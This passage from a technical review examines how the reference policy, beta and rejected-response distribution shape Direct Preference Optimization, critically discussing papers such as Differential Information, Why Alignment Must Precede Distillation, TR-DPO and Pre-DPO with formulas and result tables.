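Some tasks need the average log-ratio over a third distribution and not the ratio at each point. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, treat this average as a problem of its own. They write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_*}\left[\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(p_*\|p_1)-\mathrm{KL}(p_*\|p_0).$$

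In DPO, for example, if $p_*$ is the policy, $p_0$ the preferred distribution and $p_1$ the rejected one, this is the policy's average reward in the objective that Pan and colleagues derived. The policy may come to write responses unlike any in the preferred or rejected data, and a classifier trained on that data is unreliable on such responses.

Estimating a single number can still be hard, even though it is a simpler target than a whole function. Amalanshu and colleagues consider confidence intervals that must be valid for any $p_*$, even when $p_0$ and $p_1$ are known exactly. With $N$ samples from $p_*$, the interval is very likely to be at least as wide as the sum of the two KL divergences above, minus $2\log N$. If the divergences sum to 40 nats, 10,000 samples still leave an interval about 22 nats wide. This is a worst case, and assumptions about $p_*$ could narrow the interval.

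Amalanshu and colleagues propose routing the path from $p_0$ to $p_1$ through $p_*$, so that the estimator trains on samples like those on which it will be used. This reduced the average error in most of their tests. One test used text indirectly, by representing encyclopedia articles as 64 numerical features, fitting a density model to these and estimating ratios between mixtures of topics. The estimators never processed token sequences or a language model's probabilities. The paper also warns that a good estimate of the average does not readily yield the gradient needed to optimise it, so the method is better suited to measuring a policy than to training one.

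### What each remedy would need for text

| Remedy | Samples needed beyond those from the two distributions |
|---|---|
| Normalised gradients and exponential loss | None |
| Telescoping chain | From every intermediate distribution |
| Multinomial classifier | From at least one overlapping auxiliary distribution |
| Learned features | None, but an invertible network |
| Conditional probability path | From points all along the path |
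| Path through a third distribution | From points along the path and from the third distribution |

None of these papers reports a trial on a language model's outputs. The usual ways of making intermediate samples also transfer poorly to text, partly because a weighted sum of two sentences is not a sentence. Joining the first half of one answer to the second half of another gives a valid sequence of tokens, but often one that neither model would write. A classifier could then recognise the joined texts by their incoherence, and the links would be no easier to estimate than the original ratio.

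A developer with access to both models could instead take a weighted average of their log-probabilities for each next token and sample from the result. Gradually shifting the weight from one model to the other would give a chain of fluent intermediate models. Saved checkpoints from a fine-tuning run might serve the same purpose. Both approaches require extra sampling, and neither is possible if the developer has only a dataset of finished responses and no access to the models that produced them.

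An older solution from NCE needs no intermediate distributions chosen in advance. The user fits a model, makes it the new noise distribution, draws fresh samples from it and fits again. As Gutmann and colleagues explain, each round returns the classifier to chance level, so it has to learn what the previous model missed. In Gutmann and Hyvärinen's 2010 simulations, this gave more accurate estimates than a fixed noise distribution. The equivalent in DPO would be to make the latest policy the reference and draw the rejected responses from it.

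## Experiments in which the true distributions are known

In a simulation, researchers choose the target distribution, so they can measure how close the trained policy comes to it. With real preference data the target is unknown, and they can only judge the policy's responses. Researchers have used simulations to find out which rejected distribution leads DPO to a given target and how much of the target the reference needs to cover.

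### The rejected distribution that leads to a given target

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, assume that the chosen responses come from the reference. This is roughly true if a developer has fine-tuned the reference on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues advise. They then prove that DPO reaches a target $\pi^*$ only if the rejected distribution is

$$\pi_l(y)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}.$$

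The result also follows from the general formula for DPO's optimum, by putting the reference in place of the preferred distribution and solving for $\pi_l$. Won and colleagues reach it through a power law between two ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The differential information distribution is the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, rescaled to sum to one. It favours the responses that the reference would have to produce more often to match the target. For example, if the target differs from the reference only in writing more safe sentences, the distribution favours safe sentences.

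Under the power law, the step in log-probabilities from the rejected distribution to the reference points in the same direction as the step from the reference to the target, and is $\beta$ times as long. DPO therefore extrapolates: it learns the first step and takes another in the same direction, $1/\beta$ times as long.

Suppose the reference is uniform over a good, a middling and a bad answer, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

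| Beta | Rejected distribution that leads to the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11, 0.22, 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.21, 0.29, 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.31, 0.33, 0.37 |

At a beta of 0.1, the rejected responses have to be almost as good as the chosen ones. If the developer used the rejected distribution from the first row instead, the policy would give the good answer 99.9% of the time. Raising an estimated ratio to the tenth power also turns a 5% error into a 63% error. Some dataset builders want rejected responses that are much worse than the chosen ones, and others want small differences. By this formula, the right gap depends on beta and on how far the target is from the reference.

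### How restrictive the condition is

For any reference, rejected distribution and beta, the policy that DPO converges to is a target that satisfies the power law. But if the developer has a particular target in mind, only one rejected distribution works, and sampling from it requires the target's probabilities. A developer who had those probabilities would have little need for DPO. Won and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest approximating the target in several rounds with a strong teacher model.

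They also argue that the power law is equivalent to an ordering that other methods already assume, and so is less special than it looks. In this ordering, the log-probability margin between chosen and rejected responses is much larger under the target than under the reference, and much larger under the reference than under the rejected model. Under the power law, the two comparisons do hold or fail together, but the ordering doesn't imply the power law. Suppose three outputs have log-ratios of reference to rejected of 40, 20 and 0, and log-ratios of target to reference of 40, 10 and 0. Both sets put the outputs in the same order, with gaps of at least 10 nats, but no beta makes one set proportional to the other. The proof assumes that two classifiers must have learned the same ratio if both are almost always right, which the density-chasm examples show is false.

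### A simulation with 32 outputs

Won and colleagues tested their theory on policies over 32 outputs, where each output's probability is proportional to the exponential of an adjustable score. They drew the reference's scores at random from a normal distribution and divided them by a temperature $\tau$ to get the target's scores, so a $\tau$ above 1 makes the target flatter than the reference. At $\beta=1$, the power law requires each output's score under the rejected distribution to be twice its reference score minus its target score.

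A version with two outputs and $\tau=4$ shows what this involves:

| Distribution | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, also the source of chosen outputs | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Target | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Rejected | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Optimum if the loss omits the reference | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The last row is the differential information distribution. A policy that uses its own log-probability as the reward, without dividing by the reference, should converge to this distribution, and it did in the 32-output simulation. Here such a policy would give B a higher probability than A, although A is more likely than B under both the reference and the target.

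DPO, by contrast, converged to the target. Won and colleagues compared it with four other losses. SimPO, ORPO and SLiC score a response by the policy's probability without dividing by a reference, while Cal-DPO keeps the ratio but also pulls the implied rewards towards fixed values. For each of these losses, they tried a grid of settings and kept the one that came closest to the target. DPO still came closest at every temperature, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

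This experiment is a good check that the algebra is right and that an ordinary optimiser can reach the optimum, though it used a single random seed. It is weak evidence that DPO is the better loss, because the data were made so that DPO's optimum would be the target, and the other losses have different optima. The target also always ranks the outputs in the same order as the reference, since one is a flattened or sharpened copy of the other.

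### Do real preferences fit the theory?

DPO's log-ratio is the right reward if real preferences carry the information needed to turn the reference into the target, while the policy's log-probability is the right reward if they describe the target directly. Won and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with each reward on two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, at betas from 0.02 to 0.2. A separate reward model then scored responses to 1,000 test prompts. Responses from the models trained with the log-ratio scored higher on both datasets, and they conclude that the preferences fit the first description better.

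Another explanation is at least as likely. Without a reference, nothing in the loss keeps the policy near fluent text, so that version would probably score worse even if the power law did not hold. The experiment also could not test the power law itself, because the target is unknown.

The theory could also explain why chosen responses often become less likely during DPO. If the target is more spread out than the reference, training must lower the probability of the reference's most likely responses, which tend to include the chosen ones. Won and colleagues estimated spread by entropy, the average negative log-probability. On UltraFeedback, the policies trained without a reference had entropies between 464 and 696 nats, compared with about 374 for the reference. These policies are meant to represent the differential information distribution, but without a reference to constrain them, they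 may also assign probability to text unrelated to the preferences.

They then built a variant of DPO, DPO-PG, that raises the probability of chosen responses without raising that of rejected ones. With Gemma-2-9B trained on Magpie-Pro, DPO-PG won 24.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of general instruction-following, compared with 33.8% to 36.7% for ordinary DPO, but it did better on question-answering tests that depend on knowledge. The revised version of the paper, *Differential Information Distribution*, reaches the same conclusion about both kinds of task and adds experiments with Qwen3-4B. A falling probability for chosen responses is therefore not always a fault, although DPO-PG changes the whole update, not just the spread.

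### References that cover fewer modes

In Won and colleagues' simulation, the reference gives every output a reasonable probability. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, study references that have lost some of the desired outputs. Developers often distil a large model into a small one by training the small model on the large one's outputs, then run preference training on the small model with itself as the reference. Distillation tends to drop rare outputs, so Cha and Cho recommend aligning the large model first and distilling it afterwards.

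Their controlled experiment takes place in a plane. The true distribution is a mixture of eight narrow Gaussians, placed on a three-by-three grid with the centre missing. One corner Gaussian is the target, and the reward falls from 10 at its centre towards zero with distance. A mixture of six Gaussians, fitted to samples from the true distribution, serves as the larger model. Mixtures of four or three, distilled from a sharpened version of the six, serve as the smaller ones. Both pipelines end with a model of the same size:

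- **Distil first:** the four- or three-part mixture is the starting point and the reference for alignment.
- **Align first:** the six-part mixture is the starting point and the reference, and distillation to four or three parts comes last.

Cha and Cho measured overall recall and target precision. Overall recall is the average log-density that a model assigns to samples from the true distribution, and target precision is the average log-density of the model's own samples under the target. In one example, distilling from six parts to four, before any alignment, lowered recall from −2.01 to −2.96 and target precision from −34.8 to −51.5.

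They ran 20 seeds per setting with DPO and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Aligning first gave higher reward and higher target precision in almost every setting. It also gave more consistent results across seeds, except with DPO on a fixed dataset, where the two pipelines varied about equally. Training longer did not fix the distil-first pipeline. With a KL coefficient of 1 or more, it sometimes had the higher recall, but its samples missed the target.

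The formula for the KL-penalised optimum predicts this last result. The target's centre is 1.5 units, or nearly seven standard deviations, from its nearest neighbours. If the reference has lost the target but kept a neighbour at its true width, the reference's density is about six billion times lower at the target's centre than at the neighbour's. At a coefficient of 1, the reward favours the target by a factor of only about 20,000, so the best policy stays close to the reference. The same factor is more than enough when the target is one of six roughly equal parts of the reference.

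At a coefficient of 0.1, the reward's factor is $e^{99}$, and the best policy is close to the target with either reference. A small enough coefficient can therefore compensate for a mode missing from the reference, as long as the reference's probability there isn't exactly zero. When the distil-first pipeline fails at small coefficients, something else must be the cause, perhaps the samples. The six-part reference produced more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-part one.

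The design can't separate these causes, because the two pipelines differ in the reference, the policy's starting point, its size during alignment and the model that generates the early samples. Cha and Cho did not try starting from the small model with the large one as the reference, which would have isolated the reference's effect.

### Does the gradient starve?

Cha and Cho explain theoretically why DPO should fail with such a reference. The loss weights each pair by $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is beta times the amount by which the policy's log-probability gap exceeds the reference margin. If the reference gives the chosen response a tiny probability and the rejected one a moderate probability, the reference margin is very negative. They conclude that $z$ is then large even when the policy's own gap is near zero, so the weight vanishes and the policy never learns the pair.

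The table shows the weight for a pair whose chosen response is a million times less likely than the rejected one under the reference. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so at first $z$ is zero and the weight is one half, as for every other pair. A gap of zero means that the two responses are equally likely under the policy.

| Policy's odds, chosen to rejected | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.7 | Weight at β = 1 |
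|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 (start) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.00006 | 0.000001 |

Starvation does occur at a beta of 0.7 or 1, but only as training changes the policy. At 0.1, a common value, the pair keeps a useful weight until after the policy has reversed the ranking. The original argument would hold from the first step if a developer started from a model that assigns both responses equal probability and used a different, low-coverage checkpoint as the denominator.

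Their argument about PPO has the same gap. They show that the KL penalty on a desired response grows without limit as the response's probability under the reference goes to zero, but this assumes that the policy already gives the response a substantial probability. The penalty starts at zero and grows as the policy raises the response's probability.

### Aligning SmolLM2 before or after distillation

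Cha and Cho repeated the comparison with SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. They treated the 1.7-billion-parameter model as the true distribution and trained a 360-million-parameter model on ten million texts sampled from it. They then distilled that model into one with 135 million parameters. The reference was the 360-million model when alignment came before distillation and the 135-million model when distillation came first. The target was another 135-million-parameter model, distilled from the 360-million one at a low sampling temperature, which favours its most likely text. Responses with a higher probability under this target model earned a higher reward or were preferred over the alternative.

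With PPO, aligning first gave higher reward, target precision and target recall than distilling first, averaged over three seeds. Even before its final distillation, the aligned 360-million-parameter model had higher reward and precision than the final model from distilling first. With DPO on fresh samples, aligning first again gave higher reward and precision, but distilling first gave slightly higher recall. Models trained with either algorithm eventually collapsed to producing a few near-identical texts, so Cha and Cho picked checkpoints from before the collapse.

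The results support the recommended order, but they don't clearly support the explanation for it. The target consists of the 360-million-parameter model's most likely text, so it is not a rare behaviour that distillation would drop, and the smaller reference probably covers it well. A larger model may simply be easier to align. Both algorithms also used a beta of 0.7, which keeps the policy much closer to the reference than the values developers usually choose.

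### How many samples a rare target needs

The sampling problem doesn't depend on the gradient argument. If the reference almost never writes a desired response, a dataset sampled from it will rarely contain one. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the cost with the quantity

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\max\bigl(\pi^*(y)-M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),\,0\bigr),$$

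which is the part of the target's probability that exceeds $M$ times the reference's. By a result that Block had proved earlier with Polyanskiy, imitating the target to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least about $M$ reference samples, where $M$ is the smallest value that brings this quantity down to $\varepsilon$. Suppose the target gives the good answer a probability of 0.6, the reference gives it 0.01 and covers everything else well, and the allowed error is 0.05. Then $M$ is 55. If the reference gives the good answer one chance in a million, $M$ is 550,000.

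Sriraman and Block apply this to best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses from the reference and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. They measure success by how often the returned response beats a new response from the reference. They prove that, even with a perfect reward model, any method that only samples and scores needs roughly $M$ samples in some cases to do nearly as well as the target. With an imperfect reward model, their upper bound on the shortfall includes $N$ times the model's error rate on pairs, because drawing more samples makes it more likely that the returned response is one whose score is too high. With 550,000 samples, that error rate would have to be far below one in 550,000 for the bound to guarantee anything.

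Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, but training faces a similar limit. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define a coverage coefficient that is at most the largest ratio of the target's probability to the reference's. They prove that when all pairs come from the reference, the number of pairs needed in the worst case grows in proportion to this coefficient. If a different model supplies the pairs, the number depends on that model's coverage instead. They also analyse a version of DPO that keeps the original reference in the loss but draws each new batch from the latest policy. Each round improves the coverage, so the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The proofs assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy class is simple and contains the target.

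Coverage by the sampler and coverage by the denominator are thus separate problems. A stronger model can supply good responses that the reference rarely generates, and a smaller beta reduces how much the reference counts against them. Poor coverage can also mean that optimisation needs to be more accurate. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a level of accuracy that is sufficient at each training step, and this level rises as the base model's coverage of the policy it has to match gets worse.

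### Large models and human labels

The researchers had to construct the target distribution in order to know it, which kept the problems small. With 32 outputs and batches of 512 pairs, each output appears among the chosen ones about 16 times per batch on average. In real preference data, almost every response appears only once, and the policy's behaviour on all other text depends on how the network generalises. Cha and Cho used language models that generated text from a single prompt, the word "The". Cha and Cho note that distillation may discard less, or different things, in models with 70 billion parameters.

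The labels in these experiments also came from an oracle that is always consistent. Human annotators disagree, and their choices don't come from a known distribution, so researchers using human data can't compute the distance to the target or check the power law. They can only compare the responses of policies trained with different references.

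## Language-model experiments that replace or update the reference

### What released models use

Three recent open models use the starting checkpoint of preference training as the reference. In *Olmo 3* (2025) the reference is the initial policy, and in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) it is the supervised fine-tuned model. In *Limite 1B* (2026) both policy and reference start from a distilled "soup", an average of several models' weights. According to *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), this choice is the default in the training libraries LLaMA-Factory and TRL, which freeze a copy of the starting policy if the user names no other reference. A fixed reference saves memory because developers can store its log-probabilities before training, as in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

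The values of beta vary more. Olmo 3 and Limite 1B divide each log-ratio in the loss by the number of tokens in the response and use a beta of 5, compared with the usual 0.1. For a 500-token response, this acts like a beta of 0.01 in ordinary DPO. LLM-jp-4 uses 0.5 without dividing by length, which is a far tighter constraint. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained eight open models on many preference datasets, using the length-normalised loss with a beta of 5 for seven of them and 0.5 for the other.

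The Olmo 3 team kept beta fixed and tuned the learning rate and the number of pairs. Performance improved up to a point that depended on the task, then declined with further training. The results therefore depend on when training stops as well as on where the loss has its minimum, which complicates every comparison of references below.

### How tightly to hold the policy

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the most complete set of experiments on this question. They started from two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. Every experiment used the same 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from various models scored by GPT-4. For each prompt, the chosen response is the highest-scoring of four, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other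 three.

The trained models answered the roughly 800 prompts in AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4 compared each answer with its own. The scores here are win rates in percent, corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. In the first experiment, the reference was the starting model and only beta changed.

| Beta | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Mistral pairs ranked correctly by implied reward | Mistral pairs ranked correctly by policy probability |
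|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate | 76.6% | 70.4% |

The best beta was five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that the developers of both model families had used, but halving it further did serious damage. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also did best with a beta of 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001.

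The last two columns fit the formula for DPO's optimum, in which the reference's probabilities multiply the evidence from the data. Before training, the Mistral model gave the rejected response the higher probability in more than half of the pairs. At a beta of 0.1, the implied rewards ranked most pairs correctly, but the policy still ranked them at chance level because the evidence had not outweighed the reference margin. A smaller beta fixed the policy's ranking but did not guarantee good text, since the policy with the best ranking had the worst score of the five.

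Liu, Liu and Cohan traced part of the damage to individual tokens. As beta fell, a small set of tokens became much less likely, in extreme cases by a factor of about 22,000. Among frequent tokens, the one that ends a response had the largest drop, so the responses grew longer. The KL penalty applies to whole responses and does little to prevent such large changes to a few tokens.

### Training without the reference, or without the prompt

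They then removed the reference from the loss and used $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ alone as the reward. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising reward plus $\beta$ times the policy's entropy. The optimum is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which is the usual formula with a uniform reference. In another variant, they used the starting model's probability of the response without the prompt as the denominator. They trained each version from the Mistral model and tuned $\beta$ separately for each.

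| Denominator | Best beta | Score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, given the prompt | 0.01 | 16.25 | 359 |
| Starting model, without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 389 |
| None | 100 | 12.84 | 745 |

With a value of 100, these runs end far from their theoretical optimum. At that optimum, a response that wins 75% of comparisons would be only about 1% more likely than its rival, and every other string of tokens would have a comparable probability. The policy writes sensible text because it starts from a fine-tuned model and training stops early.

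ORPO uses no reference and adds a term for imitating the chosen responses. Its published score in a comparable setting was 14.7, which is higher than DPO's score at a beta of 0.1 but lower than DPO's score at 0.01. Earlier reports that ORPO was better had compared it with a badly tuned DPO.

### A stronger model as the reference

In their third experiment, Liu, Liu and Cohan kept the same starting policies and pairs but used a more capable model as the reference, either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They again tuned beta for each combination.

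| Policy | Reference | Reference's own score | Best score after DPO | Best beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Itself | 7.57 | 16.25 | 0.01 |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 1 |
| Mistral | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 0.01 |
| Tulu 2 | Itself | 8.50 | 10.46 | 0.02 |
| Tulu 2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 7.85 | 1 |
| Tulu 2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 11.17 | 1 |

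A stronger reference helped when it came from the same family as the policy. The paper's explanation is that models with similar architectures or pretraining data are more compatible. They evidently don't need a shared vocabulary, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 split text into different tokens. This works because DPO needs only the probability of the whole response. But the paper offers no way to measure compatibility, and Llama 3 improved Tulu 2 by just 0.7 points over its own best result, which leaves only one clear success.

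The formula suggests that the Mistral policy succeeded largely by copying the stronger model. As beta grows, the optimum approaches the reference. At a beta of 10, a response that wins 75% of comparisons gains only 12% in odds over its rival, so the preference labels have little effect and the loss mostly trains the policy to reproduce the reference's log-probability gaps. The policy still scored 18.74 at that beta, most of the way to its best result, and its best score did not exceed the stronger model's own. A developer who can run Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 might do as well by starting from it.

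*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes training a policy against several references instead of one. The loss is a weighted sum of DPO losses, one for each reference, so training balances the margins measured against each of them.

### Repeated rounds on the same pairs

A developer without a stronger model can make one by running DPO, then use the result as the reference for another run on the same data. Write $\pi_0$ for the original reference and $\pi_k$ for the optimum after $k$ rounds. Each round multiplies its reference by the same factor:

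$$\pi_k\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}\left(\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}\right)^{1/\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_k\;\propto\;\pi_0\left(\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}\right)^{k/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum of a single round at $\beta/k$. If the rounds use different betas, the exponent is the sum of their reciprocals. For Bradley-Terry annotators, $e^{r}$ replaces the density ratio and the arithmetic is unchanged. The second round has the same optimum whether it starts from the original model or from the first round's result, because the formula does not depend on the starting point.

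In the earlier three-answer example with a matched reference, a second round at $\beta=1$ gives 0.92, 0.08 and 0.004, the same as one round at $\beta=0.5$. So with unlimited data and complete training, a smaller $\beta$ would achieve the same result as updating the reference.

An appendix by Liu, Liu and Cohan allows a rough check. They used their best Mistral policy, trained at 0.01, as the reference and retrained the original Mistral model on the same pairs.

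| Beta in the second run | Single-round beta with the same optimum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00999 | 15.20 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 16.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.0091 | 14.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 15.07 |
| 0.005 | 0.0033 | 14.80 |

The first three runs have almost the same theoretical optimum as their reference policy, which scored 16.24. Their scores range from 14.99 to 16.75, so the optimum alone does not determine the result. Two rounds with a beta of 0.01 scored 15.07, whereas the single round at 0.005, which has the same optimum, scored 12.36. Using two rounds apparently avoided some of the damage from a very small beta. The best retrained policy scored only half a point higher than one well-tuned round.

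### A reference that moves during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference within a single run and call the method trust-region DPO, or TR-DPO. It has two versions. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A soft update moves the reference's weights part of the way towards the policy's:

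$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

They describe a soft update at every step, with $\alpha$ around 0.6. At that rate the reference trails the policy by only a step or two, so it barely restrains the policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead describes averaging once every set number of steps, which keeps the policy anchored to a fixed reference between updates.

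Updating the reference is meant to counter overoptimisation, the decline in quality once a policy has moved too far from its reference. During DPO, the chosen and rejected responses often both lose probability, which shifts to other text. The loss also flattens as the gap between their implied rewards grows, and Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that training then has trouble reversing an early drop in probability. Copying the policy into the reference resets every log-ratio to zero and restores the slope and curvature of the loss.

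A small experiment illustrates this with a network that can produce only nine sequences and a dataset of one pair. Over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved some probability to the seven sequences outside the pair, while both versions of TR-DPO took probability away from them. The DPO loss does not fix the probabilities of those seven sequences, so the difference comes entirely from the training path.

On Llama 3 8B models trained with UltraFeedback, the gains were large. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores and win rates on Arena-Hard.

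| Method | Base model, AlpacaEval 2 | Base model, Arena-Hard | Instruct model, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct model, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft, α = 0.8 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard, τ = 32 | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The DPO scores come from an earlier paper whose set-up the new experiments replicated, so differences in training code could explain some of the gap. The method helped IPO even more, raising its base-model score from 14.4 to 29.5 with soft updates. IPO uses a squared error with a fixed target, which is a gain of $1/(2\beta)$ nats for each chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference. After $k$ complete rounds the required gain totals $k/(2\beta)$, so here too the update works like a smaller beta.

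Changing the update interval $\tau$ seems to have much the same effect as changing beta. On the Llama base model, shortening $\tau$ from 256 steps to 32 raised the score from 20.3 to 27.7. Intervals below 16 steps made training unstable, as too small a beta did for Liu, Liu and Cohan. The Llama comparison lacks a fair control, which would be ordinary DPO run in the same code with a range of smaller betas.

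Results on smaller Pythia models were mixed. With GPT-4 as judge, 500 test prompts per comparison and a beta of 0.05, TR-DPO beat DPO in eight of twelve comparisons across three model sizes, two tasks and both kinds of update. One of the largest gains, a win rate of 49.4% against 41.0% on summaries of forum posts, is hard to attribute to the method. By the stated settings, that run had about 573 steps and updated the reference only once, at step 512. The learning rate had by then fallen to roughly an eighth of its peak, so the last 61 steps could have changed the policy only slightly. The gap is also only about two standard errors.

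The Pythia experiments include a sweep of beta on Anthropic's dialogue data with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. At a beta of 0.03, TR-DPO ended at the same KL divergence from the fine-tuned model as DPO did at 0.01. That agrees with the formula, since two hard updates divide the run into three stretches and $3/0.03=1/0.01$. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the soft version reached the same divergence and the last stretch used very little of the total learning rate. More importantly, at that divergence TR-DPO got higher GPT-4 ratings for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and kept more probability on both the chosen and the rejected responses. Its best rating over the whole sweep was also higher than DPO's.

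This is the most direct evidence that a moving reference can do something tuning beta cannot, although it rests on one small model and ratings for 150 provocative prompts. Broader tests showed little difference. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tasks, the Llama base model averaged 71.2 with DPO and 71.1 or 71.3 with TR-DPO. TR-DPO added only 3% to 4% to training time, but it requires keeping the reference in memory.

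### Pre-DPO

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-round procedure from Liu, Liu and Cohan's appendix as its method. The first run trains a policy and can use DPO or SimPO, which has no reference. The second run starts again from the original model and trains on the same pairs, with the policy from the first run as the reference. The paper calls this trained reference a guiding reference model.

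The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, each in a base and an instruct version. The base models first had supervised fine-tuning and then trained on UltraFeedback. For the instruct models, a reward model scored six of the model's own responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. Averaged over both kinds of first run, the second run added 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. The largest gain, from 13.1 to 18.1, was on the Llama base model with a guide trained with SimPO.

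The search for the best beta covered the same seven values, from 0.005 to 1, for ordinary DPO and for the second run, so the formula can be used to compare the two methods. The last column gives the single beta with the same optimum as both runs together, calculated from the sum of their exponents.

| Model | DPO score | Score after second run | Beta, DPO | Beta, second run | Equivalent single beta |
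|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| Llama 3.2 3B instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.0049 |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0083 |

For the two base models, the equivalent beta is nearly the same as the beta DPO used, so a smaller effective beta cannot explain their gains. For Llama instruct, it is half the beta DPO used. The search included no values between 0.01 and 0.05, so plain DPO with a beta of 0.025 might have matched the improvement. Both base models did best at the smallest beta in the search, 0.005, so it is unclear whether DPO would have improved with an even smaller one.

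The gains are modest relative to the benchmark's uncertainty, since Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.8 points. On Arena-Hard, the second run with a DPO guide raised Qwen instruct from 62.9 to 68.8 but lowered Qwen base slightly, from 33.1 to 32.6. Extra computation does not seem to explain the gains, because two passes over the data with the original reference gave 11.0 on Llama base and 35.2 on Llama instruct, well below the second run's scores.

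### Does a trained reference reweight the examples?

Pan, Shen and colleagues attribute the gains to reweighting. Their $\lambda$ is a pair's weight in the gradient, the $\sigma(-z)$ defined earlier, where $z$ is beta times the amount by which the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses exceeds the reference margin. With a guiding reference, the weights no longer all start at one half. If beta is 0.05 and the first run increased a pair's gap by 40 nats, that pair starts the second run with a weight of 0.88. If the first run decreased the gap by 40 nats, the pair starts with a weight of 0.12. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that the first run learned, and gives less weight to pairs that are difficult, mislabelled or in conflict with the rest.

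This description of the loss is correct and consistent with the formula. The reference enters the gradient only through $\lambda$, so it changes the optimum only by reweighting. Cha and Cho describe the reference margin as a constant offset for each pair. When a dataset contains many judgements of the same two responses, training settles where the weighted gradients in the two directions cancel, and a different reference moves that point.

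UltraFeedback has only one judgement per pair, so no opposite label offsets that judgement's effect on training. The weights then affect which pairs shape the network before training stops, and a trained reference could help in a way the formula doesn't describe.

The size of the targets suggests how. At a beta of 0.005, a response that wins 75% of comparisons should gain 220 nats over its rival, which one pass over the data is unlikely to achieve. In the second run on Llama base, the target is the gap the first run reached plus 22 nats. This is much easier to reach, and it varies from pair to pair according to what the network could learn. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

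Pan, Shen and colleagues report that the average $\lambda$ after training is higher with a guiding reference, but this is weaker evidence of better data use than it looks. A guiding reference with wider gaps raises $\lambda$ automatically, unless the new policy widens its own gaps by as much.

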